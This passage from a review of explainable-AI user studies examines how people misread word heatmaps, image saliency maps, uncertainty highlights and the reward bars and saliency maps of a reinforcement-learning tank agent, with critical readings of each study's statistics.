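A more recent experiment gives indirect support for substitution. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 crowdworkers a simple system that adds up a fixed score for each word to decide whether a restaurant review is positive. It makes odd mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the system's answers for new sentences, and rated how predictable it felt. The researchers added random noise to the word scores for some participants, who made worse predictions but did not rate the system as less predictable.

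The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive, which made the system feel familiar. In a companion experiment with made-up shapes, where participants had no opinions to rely on, ratings did track how predictable the system was. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The effect of word length is the best evidence that visual perception influenced the ratings. Every character had the same width, so a ten-letter word's coloured box was twice as large as a five-letter word's, and a larger patch of red could easily look more important. This would not explain why English ratings fell again for words longer than eight characters. That fall became steeper over roughly the first 55 sentences and then weakened, and the researchers have no explanation for the steepening.

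Comments also show that people judged colours against each other. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words were a deeper red, and another counted four shades and gave the third darkest a 3. Some people mistook very pale colours for no colour. One gave a surname a 1 and wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice" it.

The evidence for learning is that ratings rose over the session. Participants may have started cautiously to leave room for stronger colours later, and one wrote that they now understood the range of reds better. The German sentences were longer, so participants who read them saw more coloured words per sentence, which could explain why their ratings levelled off sooner. However, higher ratings are not necessarily better, and tiredness or a change in how people use a seven-point scale could produce the same rise without anyone learning to read the map.

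### Colour correction and bar charts

The two redesigned displays were meant to remove these distortions. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary heatmaps, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

Colour correction uses the statistical model from the first English study to predict how important each word will seem to people. The predicted bias is b = p − p_ref, where p is the word's predicted importance and p_ref is the predicted importance of the same colour in a neutral reference setting. The program makes the word slightly paler if b is positive and slightly redder if b is negative. Changing one word's colour can change the ranks of the others, so the program goes through the sentence many times, making smaller and smaller adjustments. In a sentence beginning "many thanks", for instance, it made "thanks" paler and "many" redder.

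The bar display leaves the text uncoloured and gives each word a separate bar. Every word gets the same drawing area regardless of the word's length, and readers can judge each bar against a visible top and bottom.

The table shows which factors had a significant effect on ratings with each display.

| Factor | Ordinary heatmap | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | No |
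| Saliency rank | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word frequency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the session | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | No | Yes |

Replacing the highlighting with bars removed the effect of word length, which is good evidence that the size of the coloured area had caused it. People still judged words relative to each other, although the researchers had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to prevent this.

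In this study, ratings did not drift significantly over the session even with ordinary heatmaps, so colour correction had little drift to remove. Schuff and colleagues still count the flat ratings of corrected maps as a success for the method. With corrected colours, word length still affected ratings, though the effect had a different shape, and sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation began to affect them too. This is probably because the correction adjusts colour according to such properties, so any overcorrection creates a new distortion. Colour correction also raised ratings overall by about 0.7 of a point, while bars lowered them by about 0.4.

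Part of the problem is that participants in every one of these studies varied in how high they rated words in general and in how strongly they responded to colour. The researchers suggest that any correction for a person's own opinions, such as their view of emotional words, would have to be fitted to that person.

People may also dislike bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), participants rated bars less useful than coloured backgrounds or changes in brightness for marking the words a model had attended to, in every type of medical document. In Schuff and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people found the restaurant-review system more predictable with heatmaps than with bars, but trusted it less. The format had no significant effect on how many of the system's answers they predicted correctly. Neither display showed whether a word counted as positive or negative, which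 probably limited how much either could help.

### The effect of neighbouring words

People read words in groups, so the colour of "New" might affect how important "York" looks. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) tested this with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking system. As in the 2022 studies, each participant rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 64 crowdworkers who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours from SHAP. SHAP scores a word by how much the output changes, on average, when that word is added to different combinations of the other words.

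The researchers treated two adjacent words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey". With random colours, neighbours outside the phrase had a contrast effect, so the rated word seemed less important the redder its neighbour was. A redder left-hand neighbour in the same phrase made the rated word seem more important, at least if that word had a medium colour. A right-hand neighbour in the same phrase made no significant difference.

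This pattern looks fragile. With SHAP colours, the only neighbours with a significant effect were right-hand ones in the same phrase, which had shown no effect with random colours. The effect of left-hand neighbours was only just significant (p = 0.038), and it lost significance when the researchers defined phrases differently (p = 0.08). It is fairly clear that neighbours affect a word's rating, but much less clear when they raise it and when they lower it.

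The study is more convincing as a replication. Word length and position in the session again affected ratings with both kinds of colour, and word length has now affected ratings with ordinary heatmaps in all five experiments. Sentence length had no effect in either of the new experiments. The researchers also report replicating the effect of capitalisation with both kinds of colour, but their statistics for SHAP show no significant effect (p = 0.71).

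### How much the distortions matter

In the first English study, word length, sentence length, sentiment, saliency rank and position in the session each moved the hidden number by about one unit at most, which is half a rating point on average. Colour could move the rating by six points. Some effects were larger in the German study, where full capitals and time expressions each shifted ratings by about one point. Distortions can also add up, for example when a long, emotional word appears in a short sentence.

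Neighbouring words seem to matter even less than word length. The F statistic measures how clearly a factor stands out from the noise in the ratings, though it does not directly measure the size of the effect. With random colours in the 2023 study, F was 581 for colour, 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for neighbours. With SHAP colours, it was only 19 for colour and 4 for word length. That experiment had fewer participants, and SHAP scores, unlike random ones, do not cover the colour scale evenly. Irrelevant factors may therefore have a larger share of the influence on readers when the explanation comes from a real model.

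Nobody in these experiments had to make a decision using a heatmap, so any effect on decisions has to be inferred. A half-point shift would rarely stop someone from finding the most important word in a sentence, but it could change how they rank two words with similar colours, which matters if they need the exact order.

Overlooking pale colours and disbelieving the highlights are probably more serious errors. Suppose a manager checks whether the word "she" in an application influenced a hiring system. If the word is faintly coloured, the manager may think it is uncoloured and conclude that it had no influence. If the system relied heavily on a comma, the manager may dismiss the bright red as absurd. Explanations are especially useful when a model relies on something no person would, but readers who substitute their own judgement will discount them in those cases.

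### Highlights in text from language models

Highlights on a language model's answers often mean something other than influence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used red to mark words the model was unsure of. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a model's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web before deciding. The 48 people who saw red words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no information about uncertainty. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 64.8% and 65.7%.

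Oddly, marking doubtful words made people agree more. The researchers suggest that detailed marks reassure people, and perhaps readers took the unmarked words as safe. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them visual noise. The study required participants to have a degree and some familiarity with data analysis, so less educated readers might respond differently.

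Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models highlight key facts in a question and the matching facts in their answer. With the highlights, people with limited time checked answers in 47 seconds instead of 62 and got better at recognising correct ones, but they were also more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers who treat these highlights like a saliency map would be mistaken, because the models generated them as part of their text and no one had measured whether the highlighted facts influenced the answers.

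Another approach is to replace the highlights with sentences. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied explanations for a system that detects fake reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot a fake, and learned that people look for cues such as personal detail and a coherent story. A language model then wrote explanations around those cues. The study's 166 participants rated the written explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying and more helpful for making a decision than highlighted words.

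Single words are a poor clue in this task because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. The ratings also do not show that participants understood the system better. An explanation built from people's own criteria is likely to match the judgement they would have made anyway, so it can feel clear even if the system based its decision on something else.

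## How people read heatmaps over images

Unlike a highlighted word, a coloured patch on a photograph has no clear boundary or name. If a heatmap over a picture of a train is red near the bottom, the viewer has to decide whether the red marks the wheels, the rails or the gravel, and then work out why that would lead a classifier to label the picture "train".

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide the reading of a heatmap into three stages in their Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE) model. The viewer first perceives the coloured region, which is easy if the map has strong colours and sharp edges and hard if it is pale yellow on white. In the second stage, comprehension, the viewer works out what the colours stand for, which takes some familiarity with heatmaps. In the last stage, interpretation, the viewer uses the region and what they know about the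 subject and the model to infer a reason for the output. Labarta and colleagues admit that real viewers may go back and forth between the stages, or simply guess.

CUE's example is a heatmap over a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices a red area in the middle, knows that red means strong influence, and concludes something about how the classifier recognises a tench. CUE omits the step where the viewer has to identify what the red area covers before looking for a reason. It could be the whole fish, its scales or the hand holding it, and each would suggest a different reason.

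Viewers can make mistakes at every stage of reading a heatmap. Some maps are too speckled for people to pick out a region. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, dropped three methods after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful, so their results apply only to more legible maps. Colours also vary in meaning, with blue marking regions of little influence on some heatmaps and evidence against the label on others. A viewer who assumes the first meaning when the map uses the second will ignore the regions that counted against the label.

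### An experiment with three colour scales

In March 2025, Labarta and colleagues tested whether the colour scale affects how people use a heatmap. They recruited 455 people on Mechanical Turk, 78 of whom reported impaired vision (55 colour blindness, 23 low vision or something else). Each participant saw 16 images with a classifier's prediction and a heatmap, judged whether the prediction was correct, and rated their own confidence, effort and efficiency.

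Everyone saw all three scales. BWR runs from blue through white to red, and Coolwarm is a softer blue-to-red scale. Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency, runs from dark blue to yellow.

Participants were right 51.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, although their average confidence was 73%. Based on the detailed scores, they appear to have accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. People with impaired vision were no less accurate than the others on any of the scales, but they felt less confident and less efficient. The table shows the size of these gaps, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that everyone without an impairment gave a higher rating than everyone with one.

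| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The scale designed for accessibility had wider gaps than BWR. Effort also differed, but the paper's abstract reports that it was lower for people with impaired vision, while the results section reports that it was higher.

The researchers analysed all 78 participants with impaired vision together, and a scale made for colour blindness may not help people with low vision, so these results don't show that Cividis fails colour-blind people. Lower confidence is not clearly a disadvantage here, because when everyone is close to guessing, the less confident group judges its own performance more realistically.

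Labarta and colleagues count the experiment as support for CUE because changing legibility affected how people felt about the task, but it supports the first two stages at most. According to CUE, a map that is hard to see should also be hard to interpret, but accuracy was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further. The participants were also not typical lay users, since about 58% described their experience with explainable AI as intermediate or advanced and only 13% had none.

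### Which question a heatmap answers

A viewer who sees a heatmap clearly and knows what its colours mean can still misread it, because the same map could answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort these questions by reference frame and granularity. The *reference frame* is what the explanation compares the label with. "Why husky?" compares it with nothing in particular, while "why husky and not shih-tzu?" names an alternative. *Granularity* is how specific the label is. For example, "why husky?" is more specific than "why dog?".

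To see how much the reference frame matters, suppose a classifier scores a photograph 10 for husky and 6 for shih-tzu, and we hide one part of the dog at a time.

| Hidden part | Husky score | Shih-tzu score | Drop in husky score | Drop in husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | | |
| Muzzle | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A map for "why husky?" uses the drop in the husky score, so the muzzle gets the strongest colour. A map for "why husky and not shih-tzu?" uses the drop in the husky's lead over the shih-tzu. It colours the eyes and leaves the muzzle dark, because the muzzle is equally good evidence for both breeds. Someone who sees the first map and wants to know why the classifier ruled out a shih-tzu will wrongly conclude that the muzzle decided it.

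The granularity of the categories causes similar trouble. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but is irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

Most common heatmap methods are designed to answer "why this class?". One is Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network to produce soft, blurry patches. But Elisha and colleagues argue that people rarely want only that answer, and usually want to know why the model chose this class over some alternative. They base this on reasoning about users' questions, and they evaluate the maps with computed measures of faithfulness. Nobody has yet measured how often lay viewers confuse the two questions. With a caption naming the label and the alternative, viewers would at least know which question the map is meant to answer.

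### Predicting a classifier's output

If people learn from heatmaps how a classifier works, they should be able to predict its answers for new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds but not necessarily any training in AI. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat (or, in half of the tasks, a horse). They first studied 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results, both correct and incorrect.

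Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to the pixels. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to predict. Participants earned a £0.50 bonus for each correct prediction.

People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Predicting every time that the classifier would detect the animal would have scored 71%, because it reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four without it. Participants had no way of knowing this proportion, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the classifier's behavior.

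Across both groups, participants correctly predicted the classifier's result for 79.4% of the photographs in which it found the animal, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected its results to match what they saw in the photographs, and predicted a correct result 67.3% of the time, when the true figure was 42.9%.

The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for the errors, 49.2% and 43.8%, which seem to be for the participants who saw heatmaps. If so, the maps helped mostly with predicting errors, though the study was not designed to compare types of result.

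The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of these were features a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without heatmaps, the figure was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background, colours or image quality.

So people noticed the highlighted parts but could do little with them. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons:

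- A map shows that a horse's legs mattered in one photograph, but not how far the score would fall in another photograph where the legs were hidden.
- Properties of the whole image, such as contrast or brightness, can affect the output, but they have no location to colour in. A map may even draw attention away from them.
- When the classifier misses an animal, the map is often nearly blank. It can show what supported a label but not what was missing.

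### Spotting a classifier's errors

In practice people more often face an easier task, where they already have the classifier's answer and need to decide whether to believe it. Nguyen and colleagues gave this task to 320 lay users. Each person saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and judged whether the label was right. Some had nothing else to go on, and the others also saw one of four displays:

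- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap made by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label;
- a "salient object" map from a separate program, which picks out the main object in a photograph and uses no information about the classifier;
- the three training images with the same label that the classifier represented most similarly.

About half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects, and the rest judged breeds of dog.

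| Display | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, results did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map. This casts some doubt on the idea that heatmaps help by revealing how the classifier works, because the salient object map contains no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone.

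These scores come from a deliberately hard test in which the classifier was wrong about roughly two-thirds of the photographs. Half of these errors occurred because the researchers had altered the pixels in ways that people can hardly see. Heatmaps look better in an analysis that leaves out the altered photographs and weights the others by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, with a rule to reject its low-confidence answers, decided correctly 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, however, both groups did worse than the classifier's 81.1%, while people who saw similar images reached 82.9%.

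Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to what people already know. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a kettle, but few can tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter. The heatmaps did not supply the missing knowledge, because they usually covered a large part of the dog's body without singling out any feature that distinguishes one breed from another. Even on ImageNet, heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

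Training in AI may not help much. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 76.7% of the time. Developers often score heatmaps by how well they overlap with the object in the photograph, but these scores correlated only weakly, if at all, with users' accuracy (0.22 or lower).

Two other large studies from the same period had similarly mixed results. *HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other visual methods on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made participants trust even incorrect predictions and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which vary a lot from person to person. But this objection concerns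 methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so it has little bearing on the Grad-CAM results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that heatmaps were much more useful in some scenarios than in others.

Four years after Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants in the colour-scale experiment also had to spot a classifier's errors, and they also tended to accept its answers, right or wrong. Everyone in that experiment saw a heatmap, so it can't show whether the maps helped or did harm.

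### Naming the object from a heatmap

Several 2026 studies test an earlier step, whether people can name what a heatmap highlights. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) introduce a method that scores whole shapes in an image, such as a large elongated region or a small circle, instead of pixels or square patches. They showed 43 people a heatmap next to a copy of the photograph that showed only the most important region. Participants chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method, so no method had the advantage of revealing more of the picture.

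| Method | Correct guesses | Chosen as the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |

With a fourth method, PartitionSHAP, people guessed correctly 81.6% of the time. Of the three methods in the table, Grad-CAM had the most correct guesses but was the least popular. People chose their favourite after seeing the whole photograph and the correct label, and were told to pick maps that accurately marked the relevant pixels. They therefore had to judge relevance by their own idea of what makes a dog look like a dog, and would naturally prefer a map that followed the dog's outline.

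The options also included a broad category, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". This made the test fair to people who don't know the breed, but recognising a dog could be enough to answer correctly if the other options were different animals or objects.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConEx* that ordinary heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is, so their method breaks a heatmap into named parts, such as a yellow beak. In a more demanding test, 58 participants saw an image with one part highlighted and picked the matching set of example images from five candidates. All five belonged to the same class, so recognising the animal didn't help. Participants were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% for two older methods and 20% expected from guessing.

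In both studies, a high score shows only that a region is recognisable, since people can name a beak without any belief about what the classifier does with beaks. Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study could name the ears and legs on their heatmaps but still predicted the classifier's outputs badly.

Another study, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), shows how these scores can mix up the viewer's reading of a heatmap with the quality of the map. It examined models that match images with text. A user types a word, and the heatmap should highlight the part of the image that fits it. But if the user types "cat" and the photograph contains only a dog, the map often highlights the dog.

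The cause is that these models represent words as lists of numbers, called vectors, and the vectors for related words overlap. If *s* is the similarity between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", then for methods that depend on the text vector in a linear way:

map for "cat" = *s* × map for "dog" + a remainder

Bilgiç and colleagues calculated the similarity between every pair of 1,000 ImageNet class names. It averaged 0.59 and was never zero, so a map for "cat" always partly highlights a dog in the same image. To correct this, they subtract from a word's vector the parts it shares with related words before making the map.

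They then showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked which class the model was focusing on. The options were two objects in the photograph or "none of them". The corrected maps significantly improved accuracy and raised people's confidence and trust. However, the researchers scored answers against the word that had produced the map, which participants learned only after answering. If the word was "sheep" and the map highlighted a horse, someone who answered "horse" would have read the map correctly but been marked wrong. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the maps got better, but we can't tell from it whether people got better at reading them.

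A name-the-object test can even penalise the most informative maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap for this classifier highlights the snow. Nobody could answer "wolf" from a patch of snow, so the map would fail the test, even though it shows what a user of the classifier needs to know.

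### Where heatmaps helped

Ribeiro and colleagues' own test suited heatmaps much better. Participants saw the classifier's predictions and said whether they would trust it. After they saw explanations of the same predictions, their trust fell, as it should have. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that this was a very simple case with an obvious flaw. But it shows when a heatmap is useful. The problem was in a specific part of the image, that part was clearly outside the animal, and anyone could see that snow is a bad reason to call something a wolf.

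In Nguyen and colleagues' study, accuracy on everyday photographs improved from 84.8% to 88.8% with heatmaps, which removed about a quarter of the remaining mistakes. The heatmaps may have helped simply by directing people's attention to the right object in a cluttered picture, which would explain why a map with no connection to the classifier did about as well. The improvement is useful to someone checking labels, but it shouldn't count as understanding the model.

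Heatmaps can also help people learn about the images themselves. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to teach people to tell butterflies apart and to locate tumours in X-rays. For tasks like these, viewers need to know where to look, which a heatmap can show them directly. But to predict a classifier's next answer, they need a rule that applies to new images, and they have to work out that rule themselves.

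## Saliency maps and reward bars compared in one game experiment

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment at Oregon State University that tested saliency maps, which show what an agent responds to, and reward bars, which show what it expects to gain. Participants saw one display, both or neither. The team's longer 2020 paper added the full scoring rubric, the workload results and an analysis of how people made their predictions. The main conclusion in both papers is that people needed both displays to describe the agent significantly better than people who saw neither, but the data support only part of this conclusion.

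### The tank game and its agent

The team built a game with four choices because a commercial strategy game would have been hard to use. StarCraft II offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and people watching such games often miss the decisions a researcher wants to ask about. In the team's game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, which contain forts, towns, cities and enemy tanks. Enemies are black and friends are white.

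At each decision the agent has to attack something. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or its friends do. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damaging an enemy and 100 for destroying it. After destroying its target, the agent moves to a new map with its remaining health, and when it dies its score is final. Big forts have more health than small ones, so attacking them can earn more points, but they also do more damage to the agent.

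The agent has six types of reward, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate small neural network handles each type. It receives the map as seven 40-by-40 grids, which record things like where the big forts are and how healthy each object is, and outputs the value of its reward bar for each possible attack. The agent learned these estimates over 30,000 practice games.

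### Saliency maps made object by object

Anderson and colleagues adapted a method that alters pixels in photographs. They altered whole objects instead, one fact at a time. To make the maps for one reward bar, such as enemy damage from attacking the top-left quadrant, they followed these steps:

1. Choose one of five kinds of information: health, size, friend or enemy, city or fort, and whether an object is a tank.
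2. Change that fact for a single object. A small fort becomes big, a friend becomes an enemy, a city becomes a fort, or a tank disappears. For health, try both 30% more and 30% less.
3. Run the network again and take the absolute difference between the new and old expected reward. For health, keep the larger of the two differences.
4. Give the object's location that value, and repeat for every other object.
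5. Divide by the largest value found for that reward type and kind of information in 16,855 games. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the display colours it from black through red, orange and yellow to white.

Suppose the agent expects 60 points of enemy damage from attacking a small fort, and 95 if the fort is big. The fort's size then has a saliency of 35. If the largest such difference in all those games was 70, the fort gets 0.5 on the size map.

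The last step was meant to make the five maps comparable, but it makes them easy to misread. If the largest difference for health was only 10 points, a health saliency of 5 also becomes 0.5. The fort then has the same colour on the size and health maps, although its size changed the expected reward seven times as much as its health did. The colours show each difference relative to the largest one for that kind of fact, but a viewer could easily take them for amounts of reward.

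A single decision also comes with 120 saliency maps, because the four possible attacks have six bars each and each of those 24 bars has five maps.

### Four groups and fourteen decisions

The 124 participants had no training in AI. The researchers ran 55 sessions of one to six people in September and October 2018, and randomly chose which explanation everyone in a session would see. The published percentages and test statistics imply the following groups, where "game players" have at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games.

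| Group | People | Engineering students | Game players | Explanation after each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31 | 12 | 26 | None |
| Saliency maps | 31 | 12 | 21 | One row of five maps, for the chosen attack |
| Reward bars | 32 | 19 | 24 | Bars for all the possible attacks |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 26 | Bars and four rows of maps |

A 20-minute tutorial compared saliency maps to where the AI's eyeballs fall and described reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Participants then worked through 14 decisions, with 12 minutes for the first and 8 for each of the others. For each decision, they first saw only the game map, clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack, and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. The explanation could therefore improve predictions only if participants learned something from it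 that applied to later decisions.

At the end, participants described the steps in the agent's method in their own words and completed the NASA Task Load Index.

### Scoring the descriptions

The rubric gives 100% for four ideas the designers wanted the agent to follow: it acts consistently (25%), tries to maximise its score (25%), attacks enemies and not friends (25%), and prefers targets that are large (12.5%) and healthy (12.5%).

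Subtler observations earn extra credit. Noticing that the agent takes future rewards into account, or that it becomes reckless when it is about to die, earns 5 points, and noticing that it prefers forts to enemy tanks earns 10. Most mistakes carry a 5-point penalty, but the penalty is 15 points for believing either that the agent has a different objective, such as attacking whatever is nearest, or that it tries to preserve itself.

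A person who writes that the agent always attacks the healthiest enemy to maximize its score would earn 87.5. One who writes that it always attacks the nearest enemy would earn 35, with 25 for consistency, 25 for enemies, and 15 deducted for the wrong objective.

Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, separately scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2% of the codes. One of them scored the rest. Changing the values for extra credit and deductions made little difference to how the groups compared. But the scoring could not be fully blind, because a description that mentions costs and rewards reveals which display its writer saw.

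### How well people described the agent

The group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). Based on the published figures, the gap was about 23 points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a study like this.

The researchers then combined groups to compare people who saw each display with those who did not. The 62 people who saw reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, scored higher than the 62 who did not (p = 0.012). The 61 who saw saliency maps scored somewhat higher than the 63 who did not, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.086). The differences were a little under half a standard deviation for bars and about a third for maps.

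Much of the bars' advantage may come from one item in the rubric. Forty-six people wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen bars. Each received 25 points for this, which accounts for about 10 of the roughly 14 points separating the average scores of people with and without bars. The rubric also gives credit for describing the agent as assigning scores and acting on them. Reward bars show this directly, so some of these people may only have been describing the screen.

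Differences on the subtler items are less certain. Nine of the 13 people who said the agent considers future rewards had seen reward bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it acts recklessly near death had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw each display, so splits this uneven would often occur by chance.

Reward bars also seemed to take more effort. People who saw them rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54). The comparison leaves out the group with no display, so it does not show how much effort either display added. Half of the people with bars also had four rows of maps to read, which may explain some of the extra demand.

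The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars ran over the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, its members also took longer than the researchers had calculated by adding together the extra time each display took on its own. But that calculation allowed for only one row of maps, and this group had four.

### The agent's "paranoia"

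The reward bars revealed a flaw in the agent. Even when it was about to attack an enemy, the bars for friendly damage were often strongly negative, as if it predicted that it would badly hurt its friends later. But it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. The researchers called this the agent's paranoia and traced it to SARSA, the agent's learning method.

SARSA updates each expected reward after every practice move:

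Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [R_c(s,a) + γ Q_c(s′,a′)]

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the agent's latest experience. That experience is the reward it just received, R_c, plus the discounted value of its next move, a′, in the next situation, s′. The weight α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.9.

During training, the agent sometimes moved at random, because an agent that never experiments may miss better options. The share of random moves fell from 90% to 10%. Some of these moves hit friends, and the learning update passed the losses back to the agent's estimates for the preceding moves, including sensible attacks on enemies. The random moves stopped when training ended, but the losses remained in the estimates.

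These losses can add up. Suppose the agent loses 300 points for hitting a friend, 10% of its moves are random, and half of the possible targets are friends. It then hits a friend by accident on 5% of moves and loses an average of 15 points per move. Over a long game, the discounted loss from all later moves is 15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 15 × 9 = 135. The agent's bar for friendly damage would show −135 for an attack on an enemy fort, even though the trained agent will not make those accidental attacks.

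Only eight people described the paranoia, and all eight had seen reward bars. If bars had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 300. One of the eight wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to do a lot of damage to its own side. The study's highest-scoring participant noticed that by the third decision the agent put a positive value on its own destruction, because staying alive would mean attacking friends.

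But another 54 people saw the bars and did not mention the problem, although some of them may have noticed it. The problem was hard to spot because the bars accurately showed the numbers the agent used. A viewer who concluded that the agent expected to harm its friends had read the display correctly, but would have been wrong to predict that it would harm them. To recognise the problem, people had to compare the bars with the agent's behaviour over several decisions.

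### Predicting the next attack

No group was clearly best at predicting what the agent would do. On four easy decisions, at least 75% of the group with neither display predicted correctly. On two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On one of these two, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions.

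Reward bars seemed to help participants predict the agent's action when an enemy tank was on the map. Many participants expected the agent to attack the tank, either because it was weak or it was threatening a friendly city. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, perhaps because none of its six reward types referred to them. At one such decision, only 19 predictions were correct, about two-thirds of them from people who had seen bars.

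At three other decisions (6, 9 and 11), the group with both displays made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Anderson and colleagues think people with both had too much information to process. At decision 6, a participant with no display correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both tried to consider the agent's health, the enemies' health, and which objects were friends, and chose the wrong quadrant.

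This explanation is plausible, and the time people took is consistent with it, but three decisions out of 14 are weak evidence. The researchers picked out this pair of groups after seeing the results. If the four groups were ranked at random at each decision, there would be about an 85% chance that some pair would come first and last, in the same order, at three or more of the 14 decisions.

The team's own accounts of the predictions also differ. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, wrote that bars had helped people predict more than maps had, though very inconsistently. The 2020 paper had said it was unclear whether bars helped at all. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, later reanalysed the same predictions with a more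 sensitive score. Marking answers only right or wrong treats a near miss like a terrible guess, so they calculated how much worse the person's choice was in the agent's own estimate:

loss in value = value of the agent's choice − value of the predicted choice

At the first decision, the agent valued the four options at 31, −28, −284 and −313. Picking the second-best option therefore gave a loss of 59, and picking the worst gave a loss of 344. This measure gives partial credit, but the four groups still did not differ significantly on it (p = 0.87) or on a version based on the order of the options (p = 0.59).

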